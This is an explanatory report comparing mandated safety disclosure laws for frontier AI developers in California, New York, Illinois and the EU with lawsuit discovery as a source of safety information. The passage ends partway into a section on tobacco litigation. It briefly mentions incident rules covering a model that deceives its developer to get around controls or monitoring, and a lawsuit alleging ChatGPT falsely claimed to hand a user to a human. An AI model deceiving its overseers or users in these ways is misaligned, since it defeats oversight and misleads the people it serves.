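# Verified public safety reports and lawsuits as sources of information about AI developers

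## How safety information about AI reaches the public

Companies that build advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, add safeguards and keep records of what goes wrong after release. Most of what they learn stays inside the company. Outsiders can learn about it in two main ways. A law can require the developer to publish or report what it knows (required disclosure), or a lawsuit against the developer can force documents and testimony to become public (litigation-driven disclosure). Lawmakers, lawyers and researchers disagree about which route to rely on, and about whether a company that discloses should get some protection from lawsuits in return.

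### Safety information and who holds it

Safety information is what a developer knows about a model's dangerous capabilities, test results, safeguards, failures and incidents. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sorts this information into three categories. The first, development and deployment, covers how a company trains a model and where people use it. The second, risks and harms, covers safety test results, accidents and "near misses". The third, mitigations, covers technical safeguards, internal procedures and times when they failed.

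People outside an AI company can notice how a released product affects them, but they cannot examine a model before its release, read the company's unpublished test reports, or look for patterns across millions of private conversations. Near misses are even harder to learn about, because nobody was hurt and so nobody complains. Kolt and colleagues pointed out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of more than 2,000 reports, covered only tangible harms from systems already in use. Governments have had the same trouble. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

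### Required, verified, public

Debates about transparency tend to conflate three properties of information, each of which can occur without the other two. Information is required if a statute or regulation mandates it. It is verified if someone independent of the developer has checked it against the underlying evidence. It is public if anyone can read it.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the largest AI developers to assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. They must send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months. The law does not provide for independent checks of the summaries and exempts them from public records requests.

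Some safety information is public but not independently verified. For example, OpenAI estimated that an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%. The company volunteered the figure, and outsiders cannot recheck it because it is based on users' private conversations.

In the least familiar case, a developer's claim is verified, but no law requires the check and the public never hears of it. Kolt and colleagues describe voluntary commitments by several developers to give the UK government "early or priority access" to models for safety research. This would happen if government testers checked a company's claim against the model itself and kept the result confidential.

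### The reporting route

Required disclosure starts when the developer's staff, sometimes with outside evaluators, test a model against thresholds the company has set for itself. At this point only the company and its contractors see the results.

The California law requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, which describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk from their most capable models. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarizes the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Anyone can read both documents, but they are summaries, and developers keep the test records.

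The developer may redact these documents before publishing them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. How much a company can hide depends largely on what counts as a trade secret. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) examined four draft state bills and found that almost any information qualifies if the firm keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value, including knowledge of what does not work. A developer could omit a novel testing procedure and still comply fully if a competitor could copy the procedure from a bare description. Hattingh also objected that the drafts contained no process for contesting a redaction. California's final text has none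 either, although the state can sue over a noncompliant document.

A developer in California must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives developers 72 hours from the time they have reason to believe an incident occurred. If someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and allow developers to report to the police or another suitable authority. Both also exempt the reports from public records requests. The agencies instead compile anonymized, aggregated yearly overviews for the legislature and the governor.

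Most reporting laws do not require an independent audit. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither California nor New York requires one. Illinois will require one every year from 2028. The auditor may see unredacted material, but the developer can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a redacted copy, and state officials also get the redacted version. This compliance audit establishes whether the company did what the statute and its own framework demand. Illinois does not require an adequacy assessment, which would judge whether the framework and safeguards reduce the risk enough, so a company that faithfully follows a weak framework can pass.

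In California, a large developer that violates the statute faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. The statute creates no private right of action, so a person injured by a model cannot collect under it. But it leaves every remedy under existing law in place, and lawsuits, the other route by which safety information reaches the public, rely on those remedies.

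### The lawsuit route

Injured people who sue AI developers mostly rely on old legal theories that apply to cars and medicines as well.

A company is negligent if it owed someone reasonable care, failed to provide it and thereby caused harm. Its internal test results are very important to plaintiffs because negligence depends largely on whether the company could have foreseen the harm.

Under strict liability, a plaintiff who claims defective design must prove that the design was unsafe and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. One test is whether the product performed as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from a University of Minnesota law journal, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide, argue that ChatGPT fails this test. Another common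 test weighs the design's risks against its benefits and considers whether a safer design was feasible.

Failure to warn is a claim that the company knew, or should have known, about a danger that users would not recognize, and did not warn them about it. A product can need a warning even if nobody could have designed it better.

A lawsuit begins with a complaint, which anyone can normally read. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* pleads defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. At this stage plaintiffs know little beyond what they could collect themselves, which in chatbot cases is mostly the conversation. For example, Zane Shamblin's family alleged that ChatGPT displayed a false message about handing the conversation to a human, according to a summary of their suit by the law firm McGuireWoods (2025). These allegations are still untested.

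The developer usually answers with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no case even if every alleged fact were true. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argued that it could not have known the shooter's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The briefs are public but contain legal argument and hardly any new facts. If the motion succeeds, the plaintiff generally never sees the company's files. When families sued the chatbot company Character.AI over harm to their children, a federal judge rejected its free speech defense and denied the company's motion to dismiss, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Google, Character.AI Move Toward Settling Teen Harm Lawsuits*.

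The next stage is discovery, in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This can bring out material that companies would not put in a report. *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that a magistrate judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to give authors and news publishers internal emails and messages from Slack, a workplace chat service. Legal advice is off limits, but the parties may dispute what that covers. *OpenAI Can Keep Atty Comms Secret After All, Judge Says* (Konnath, 2026) reports that a judge later set aside an order for the company's in-house lawyers to share their communications about deleted training data.

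Usually only the opposing lawyers and the experts they hire read discovery material, because a protective order limits who may see it. When OpenAI had to produce 20 million ChatGPT conversations in the copyright litigation, it first removed identifying details, and the data carried an "attorneys' eyes only" label, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. That label normally bars even the clients from seeing the data. The newspapers in the case told the court that confidentiality terms had by then bound the lawyers and experts for two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*.

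Discovery material can become public once a party files it with the court. The developer may then ask the judge to seal it, which would keep it out of the public record, but the judge can refuse. On December 3, 2026, in suits over the mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, a federal judge refused OpenAI's blanket request to seal the shooter's chat logs and allowed only narrow redactions, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

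A trial puts documents and witnesses before a jury in open court. Most cases settle before trial, and the public may then learn only that the parties have settled. Character.AI and Google settled "in principle" in January 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that they had disclosed no details and that the court filings contained no admission of liability.

The litigation against OpenAI could stretch for years, according to *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026). In January 2026, a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 suits, including the Raines', partly so that they could share discovery (*OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, Daily Journal, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more.

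### One finding, two routes

Suppose a large developer simulates conversations between its new chatbot and a user who talks about suicide. The chatbot breaks its safety rules in 1 of 100 runs within the first ten messages, and in 9 of 100 after two hundred messages. These figures are invented, but OpenAI has described this weakness in its own product. It wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions", because parts of the safety training may degrade as the conversation grows.

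The developer releases the model in May with a transparency report. Neither California nor Illinois requires the report to include the March finding. Their reporting duties concern catastrophic risk, which means, roughly, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or escaping control. Suicides that follow separate conversations do not count as a single incident, however many there are. For the same reason, a death after release would not count as a critical safety incident. An Illinois auditor might come across the test while checking the company's compliance, but would have no duty to report it.

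If the testers instead found that the chatbot's refusals to help with biological weapons weakened in the same way, and this created a material risk of mass casualties, the result would belong in the catastrophic risk assessment, and the report in May would have to summarize it. Readers might see a sentence saying that protections were less consistent in extended use, with the number of messages blacked out to avoid instructing attackers. The auditor could see the full test a year or more later. Officials would receive an incident report only if harm followed.

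A lawsuit can uncover the original finding about suicide, but only after somebody has been hurt. A user dies in September, and the family finds the conversation on a phone. They quote it in a complaint the next spring, but they cannot mention the March test because they do not know it exists. If the case survives the motion to dismiss, their lawyers request every document about how the safeguards perform in long conversations. Perhaps two years after the test, they read the dated table of results, the list of people who received it, and any replies. For the claim of failure to warn, the date may matter more than the results, since it shows that the company knew before the user died. The lawyers can also question the testers under oath and have an expert examine the data. This is a kind of verification, although one side is paying the expert.

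Lawyers suing an AI developer may obtain a table of the company's internal safety data under a protective order that forbids them to share it with anyone else. The public sees the table if the lawyers attach it to a filing and the judge declines to seal it, or if they show it to a jury at a public trial. If the company settles before then, the table may never become public.

OpenAI disclosed the problem in a post on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). The post didn't include test results for long conversations or say when the company had learned of the problem. OpenAI has since published figures from its own testing of newer safeguards, including a 39% improvement in safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases on its GPT-5.5 Instant model. What the company knew in early 2025, and who knew it, remains to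 be established through discovery.

### Four positions

There are four main views on how the public should get safety information about AI. Some people would rely mainly on public reports that the law requires and independent auditors verify, since these can cover every large developer before anyone is hurt. Others prefer lawsuits, because a court can compel a company to produce its original documents, while a report gives the company's summary. A third group would give developers that publish safety reports, or meet similar conditions, a liability shield, which is a rule that protects them from some lawsuits, so that their disclosures aren't used as evidence against them. A fourth group wants both reporting duties and full liability, so that injured people can use the reports to learn what to ask for, and lawsuits can expose reports that were false or incomplete.

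## The case for verified public reports required by law

A lawsuit requires someone who has already been harmed. Frontier AI laws concern catastrophes, and supporters of required disclosure see no reason to wait for one before learning what the developer knew. They want developers to publish their findings when they release a model, in a form that outsiders can compare and auditors can check.

### The argument and the people who make it

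State Senator Scott Wiener wrote California's SB 53. The advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored it, according to the bill analysis in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025. He argued that "commonsense guardrails" would build public trust while innovation continued (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

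Researchers did much of the groundwork. In 2024, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society. After vetoing a stricter Wiener bill that year, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 follows the group's recommendations. In its analysis, a California State Assembly committee called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than the vetoed bill. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute to promote outside audits of frontier developers.

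The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) opens with the lawmakers' reasoning. The major developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public, so lawmakers concluded that reporting had to be mandatory and standardized. A legal fellow at the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech organization at Columbia University, made a similar argument in defense of a different disclosure law. AI companies "shouldn't also be the ones deciding what the public gets to know", the fellow said in the institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built*.

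The main argument for requiring these reports is their timing. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model. The regular summaries of risk from internal use that developers send to the state can cover models no customer has used, so no customer could sue over them.

A state can enforce a reporting law without proving that anyone was injured. If a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model could help with biological weapons and then skips the test, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty even if the model turns out to be harmless. A private plaintiff would have no damages to claim in that case. Reports can also cover dangers whose victims might never identify the cause. For example, a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack may be unable to learn which model the attackers used.

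Supporters also want reports that people can compare. All three state laws list the same ten subjects for a framework, so a reader can compare, for example, how two companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Illinois also requires the summaries in a machine-readable format, which makes them easier to collect. But each developer sets its own thresholds for a dangerous capability, so two companies can both report that a model stayed below the threshold and mean quite different things.

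The statutes give less support to the claim that reports cover near misses. In California, New York and Illinois, the theft of a model's weights or a developer's loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose model weights were stolen would therefore not have to file an incident report with these states until someone was hurt or killed. Developers do have to report one kind of near miss, in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring. This applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Other near misses may appear in the risk summaries if the developer thinks they bear on catastrophic risk.

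### What the laws require

The three state laws share most of their wording. Each applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and publish a short transparency report with each new model. For a smaller company, this report covers only basics such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers, those above the revenue line, must write a framework and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A well-funded start-up with few customers can therefore train a model at frontier scale and publish nothing about whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

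A large developer must publish its framework and follow it, which turns a voluntary promise into a duty that the state can enforce. The developer may still weaken the framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and with reasonable grounds.

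New York almost adopted a copy of California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to replace the whole text of the RAISE Act with California's or veto it. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the act's sponsor, then negotiated a compromise that used much of the California text but kept several of the original provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Bores introduced the amendments in the New York State Assembly (2026), and they became law through a companion Senate bill on March 27, 2026, according to the legislative tracker LegiPlex (2026). The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027.

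A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten subjects, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. New York also puts a new office in its Department of Financial Services in charge. This office can write rules, including ones that add reporting or publication requirements, for example about what happened after an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power, so the state legislature would have to amend the statute to require more. The New York office could use its authority to fill some of the gap on near misses without a new law.

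Unlike New York's amended act, the California and Illinois laws also make employees a source of information. Both protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the authorities about a violation or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. In California, an employee can sue over retaliation. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

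The European Union's AI Act relies more on the regulator. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act's stricter duties for general-purpose models begin at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act presumes that models above that level pose systemic risk. Their providers must evaluate them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 adds detail to these duties. Developers that sign it give the AI Office their full safety framework and a report on each model, but publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials therefore see far more than American officials do, while the public may see less. Signatories must also report the theft of model weights within five days even if nobody gets hurt, a near miss that the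 American states leave out.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act as amended | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Framework and audit duties: January 1, 2028 | Duties: August 2025. Enforcement: August 2026 |
| **What the public sees** | Framework; transparency report for each new model | Same as California, with a more detailed framework | Same as California, plus the audit report and a summary of it | Summary of training content; summaries of the framework and model reports where necessary (code) |
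| **What only officials see** | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California | Same as California | Full framework and model reports (code); incident reports |
| **Incident deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if imminent | "Without undue delay" (Act); 2 to 15 days, by type of harm (code) |
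| **Redactions** | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Same as California | Same as California; they also apply to the audit report | Published summaries may leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |
| **Independent check** | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit | Outside evaluation of models, with exceptions (code) |
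| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **Who may sue or fine** | Attorney General; employees may sue over retaliation | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
| **Text** | California Legislature | New York State Assembly | Illinois General Assembly | Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 |

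For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is 0.01 percent of revenue. The maximum EU fine for the same company would be about $300 million. Supporters of the state laws therefore have to count on deterrents besides the fines, such as a company's concern for its reputation and the embarrassment of being sued by an attorney general.

The public will wait some time for official information about incidents. California's first anonymized overview is due from January 1, 2027, New York's from January 1, 2028, and Illinois's by January 1, 2029. Only a handful of companies train models at this scale, so officials may have to be vague to keep the companies anonymous.

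### The Illinois audit, step by step

The audit duty in Illinois starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

The developer begins by choosing and hiring an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the work but may not make the payment, or its size, depend on the result. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience with employing or contracting people who have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. No public body licenses the auditors or assigns them to companies. (How far auditors stay independent of companies that hire them is an empirical matter, and other industries have a long record on it.)

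Next the auditor collects evidence. The statute grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may restrict copying and note-taking. Because the statute mentions only materials, an auditor who wants to question the testing staff or run the model would have to argue that the phrase covers interviews or access to the model.

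The auditor then writes a signed report. It must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviation and the explanation for it, and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for compliance have real authority. Finally, it must name the audit staff and disclose their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kind of information they examined, so that readers can judge the auditor.

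The audit covers the section of the act on frameworks, transparency reports and public statements, but the duty to report critical safety incidents is in another section. An auditor would look at incidents only as far as the developer's own framework describes how it identifies and handles them. A company could receive a clean audit in a year when it failed to report an incident, if the failure did not also breach its framework.

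The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary. The copy that goes to the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security has the same redactions. If those officials ask for access to the report, the act grants it "with redactions". The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterward, but no provision requires the company to give officials that copy. Yet the act also exempts any unredacted audit report in the officials' possession from public records requests, so the drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some. An attorney general who suspected that a redaction hid a violation would presumably have to open an investigation or sue.

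The developer's redactions weaken the audit more than the restrictions on note-taking do. The auditor sees the evidence but cannot penalize the developer. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $3 million for a repeated violation but starts from a document that the developer has redacted. The act has no procedure for checking the developer's reasons for a redaction.

Suppose a framework commits the company to measure, before each release, how much a model helps novices plan a biological attack. The auditor can confirm that staff ran the test when promised, that the result stayed below the company's threshold, and that the published summary matches the records. The company has complied even if the test was too easy to pass or the threshold was too high. The auditor may recommend better compliance procedures, but the act does not require an opinion on whether the model is safe enough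 to release.

### Checking whether the safeguards are good enough

A bill in Congress would add that opinion. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in July 2026. It went to committee and has not become law.

The bill has two tiers of verification. Large developers would need an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, except that the auditor would also have access to personnel and systems. A developer would count as large if, over the preceding 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because the definition counts spending, it would include heavily funded laboratories whose revenue is too low for the state laws to cover them, but not those with almost no revenue.

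Very large developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO). The Commerce Department would license IVOs through a new Under Secretary for AI Security. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and submit their methods for approval. An IVO could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored. This rule would give IVOs a reason to put their doubts in writing.

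The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. One natural reading is that the IVO would compare expected values. To use invented figures, if a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage, its expected cost would be $100 million a year, and it would pass if its expected annual benefits were larger. A widely used model could pass easily and still carry a risk that many people would refuse. The result would also depend on a probability that nobody knows how to estimate well. The standard is more demanding than a compliance audit, but it leaves the IVO a great deal of discretion.

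At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so that the developer could not edit it first. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will correct any problems. The IVO would then have seven more days to give an opinion on whether the corrections are adequate. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier finding that the safeguards were acceptable, it would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend or restrict the model.

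The bill would also handle redactions differently. The public would get a summary and a redacted copy of each IVO assessment, but the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could read the full report and the supporting evidence on request. Either of them, or any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the reports, could challenge a redaction as too broad, and the Under Secretary would then have 30 days to decide whether it was justified. For the simpler compliance audit, the bill copies the Illinois rule that officials get the redacted report. But another provision requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the full text, so the Under Secretary would apparently get the full audit report too.

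The bill also treats more near misses as critical safety incidents. Unauthorized access to model weights or loss of control over a model would count even if nobody was injured, and developers would have 72 hours to report either.

Supporters of the bill would have to accept limits on state regulation. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* explains that the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, independent audits and incident reporting. The clause is aimed at the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Developers would have a year after enactment to publish frameworks and arrange compliance audits. The duty to retain an IVO would begin at least a year after the first IVO with capacity to take on work was licensed, and would never begin if no organization qualified. Someone who values verification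 must weigh a modest audit requirement that Illinois has already enacted against a much stronger one that depends on Congress and on a profession that does not yet exist.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Developers can object to forced publication on two constitutional grounds. The first is that it takes their property. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and a trade secret loses its value once competitors can read it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a dispute over pesticide test data, the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property and that the government takes them if it discloses data it had promised to keep confidential. Companies that submitted data after the law warned them of possible disclosure could not claim a taking.

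The other objection is based on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts apply different tests to different kinds of compelled speech. Under strict scrutiny, the hardest test to satisfy, the state must show that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. Commercial speech gets less protection, and factual statements about a product can get even less.

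For AI companies, the main test of both arguments concerns training data. California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the sources or owners of the data, its size, whether it contains copyrighted or personal material, and when the developer collected it (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law applies to companies of any size and to systems released since January 2022.

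Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, over the law in late December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reports that xAI called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime" and argued that its datasets are valuable because they are not public. *xAI v. Bonta*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the company's claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. xAI argues that strict scrutiny should apply, that the law is too vague and that publication would be an unconstitutional taking. It later told the appeals court that even a partial list of sources could show rivals which data to collect.

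California replied that the summaries are factual product disclosures that help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The state also pointed out that xAI had not identified a specific trade secret the law would force it to publish.

The state has won so far. In March 2026 District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement against xAI while the case proceeds. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, the middle level of constitutional review. He found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, partly because the company relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" (Bloomberg Government, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026).

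xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. In a brief described in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), the institute urged a relaxed standard for laws that bring out accurate information about commercial products, so long as they do not burden the company's own speech unduly. It is notable that a free speech organization took the state's side. At the hearing on November 18, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by November 28, Popular AI reported, and developers must keep publishing in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief, so even a ruling for California would leave the constitutional questions open.

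AB 2013 is not a safety law, and it differs from SB 53 in two ways that make a takings claim against SB 53 weaker. First, AB 2013 exempts certain security, aviation and national security systems, but not trade secrets. SB 53 lets a developer redact trade secrets, so a company would struggle to argue that the state had forced it to give one away. Second, AB 2013 covers systems released before the legislature passed it in 2024, whereas SB 53 requires publication for each new or substantially modified model. Under the reasoning in *Monsanto*, developers that know the rule in advance have a weaker claim. But as Hattingh's objection to the draft state bills implies, a generous exception for trade secrets can also let developers withhold the test methods that outsiders would need to judge a result.

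A second way to protect secrets is to send the information only to officials, as the states do with incident reports. This addresses xAI's worry about rivals, but it also keeps the information from the public. The choice may be hard to reverse, because if a state promises confidentiality today and a later legislature decides to publish the old reports, developers could invoke *Monsanto* to challenge publication.

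Neither redaction nor confidential reporting fully answers the free speech claim, because the developer must still write the document, so how the law is drafted matters most here. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech and extremism, because it thought the requirement probably compelled them to express opinions on contested subjects. The same court has since let California require companies to report greenhouse gas emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but paused the rules on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

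A transparency report contains both facts and judgments. The release date, the tests that the staff ran, the scores and the names of the outside evaluators are facts about a product. Whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is a contested judgment. A developer that challenged SB 53 would probably target only the risk assessments. The state could answer that it leaves the content of the judgment to the company, which chooses its own thresholds and describes its own methods. That freedom may make the reporting requirement easier to defend in court, although it also makes the reports hard to compare.

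## The case for relying on lawsuits

People who would rely on lawsuits think they bring out information that no reporting law will. A developer writes its own transparency report and chooses what to redact, but in a lawsuit opposing lawyers choose the questions and a judge decides whether the company must answer. The Trump administration also favors liability over new rules, though mainly because it expects the threat of damages to make companies careful. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best assured if "creators are liable for what they build and generate".

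### An opponent asks the questions

In discovery, federal rules let a party request anything that is relevant to a claim or defense, proportionate to the case, and not protected by a privilege such as attorney-client privilege. This includes drafts, meeting notes, emails and chat messages. Lawyers can also question employees under oath before trial, in depositions. The company must send someone prepared to testify on its behalf about listed topics. A witness who lies commits perjury. If a company deliberately destroys electronic evidence, the judge can tell the jury to assume it would have hurt the company.

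Plaintiffs' lawyers have a reason to be thorough, because in injury cases they usually work for a share of the award and earn nothing if they lose. They can also ask follow-up questions, which readers of a transparency report cannot. If a report states that a model passed a week of safety testing, a lawyer can ask why the testing took only a week, who set the schedule and who objected, and then request the objector's messages.

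Internal disagreements about safety are important evidence in a negligence case because they can show that the company knew of a danger and had a safer option. California, New York and Illinois do not require developers to publish these disagreements. A published summary can be accurate and still omit, for example, that two senior engineers wanted to delay the release.

### Information that regulators miss

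Law professor Wendy Wagner argued in *When All Else Fails* (2006) that lawsuits are sometimes the only way to make products safer, because manufacturers may conceal the information needed to judge the danger. A regulator that depends on the manufacturer for its data cannot easily discover what the manufacturer left out. Wagner was writing about products in general, at a time when most lawyers and most of the public believed that regulators controlled dangerous products better than courts did.

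Wagner's claim applies only to products whose makers hide what they know, so it gives no reason to prefer lawsuits if companies report fully. Outsiders can rarely tell in advance whether a company will report fully.

The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group that favors regulation, cites a medical journal article that found the US Food and Drug Administration often changed drug labels several years after the evidence called for it. The center argues that lawsuits help regulators because they push manufacturers to act sooner and can uncover facts that lead to new rules.

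Zambrano (2020), in *Discovery as Regulation*, compared discovery to the subpoena power of government agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission can demand a company's financial records, and the Environmental Protection Agency can question a polluter. For other statutes, such as those on civil rights and antitrust, Congress has left much of the enforcement to private plaintiffs. Zambrano argued that these plaintiffs need similar powers, and that companies change their behavior because they know an opponent may read their files.

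One of Zambrano's examples is a suit by Disney shareholders over a payment of $140 million to a departing executive. Discovery produced 9,000 pages of transcripts, along with business records and private correspondence. Disney's board and several other companies reformed their governance because of what the documents showed, and the case influenced new federal securities rules, even though the court found in 2005 that Disney was not liable. The usual measure of discovery's value leaves out these benefits. Zambrano concluded that courts should weigh the cost of discovery against the cost of a comparable agency investigation and care less about how much money is at stake between the parties.

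This theory only partly fits AI. It concerns statutes that Congress expects private plaintiffs to enforce, whereas people injured by AI mostly sue under state common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case. California's SB 53 gives private plaintiffs no role in enforcing its safety duties. Zambrano also conceded that private litigants lack the democratic legitimacy of public officials, and he did not claim that the current amount of discovery is right.

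Nobody has good data on how the costs and benefits of discovery compare overall. *A Proposal to End Discovery Abuse* (2018), by a law professor at the University of Connecticut, argues that critics count the cost of discovery but rarely its benefits to the public. It also acknowledges that reliable evidence about what happens in discovery is very limited. The argument for relying on lawsuits therefore depends heavily on individual cases, most importantly the tobacco litigation.

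### The tobacco documents

American smokers began suing cigarette companies in 1954, and for four decades the companies defeated or outlasted them. In April 1994 the heads of seven companies told a congressional committee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The committee evidently needed the companies' files as well as sworn testimony.

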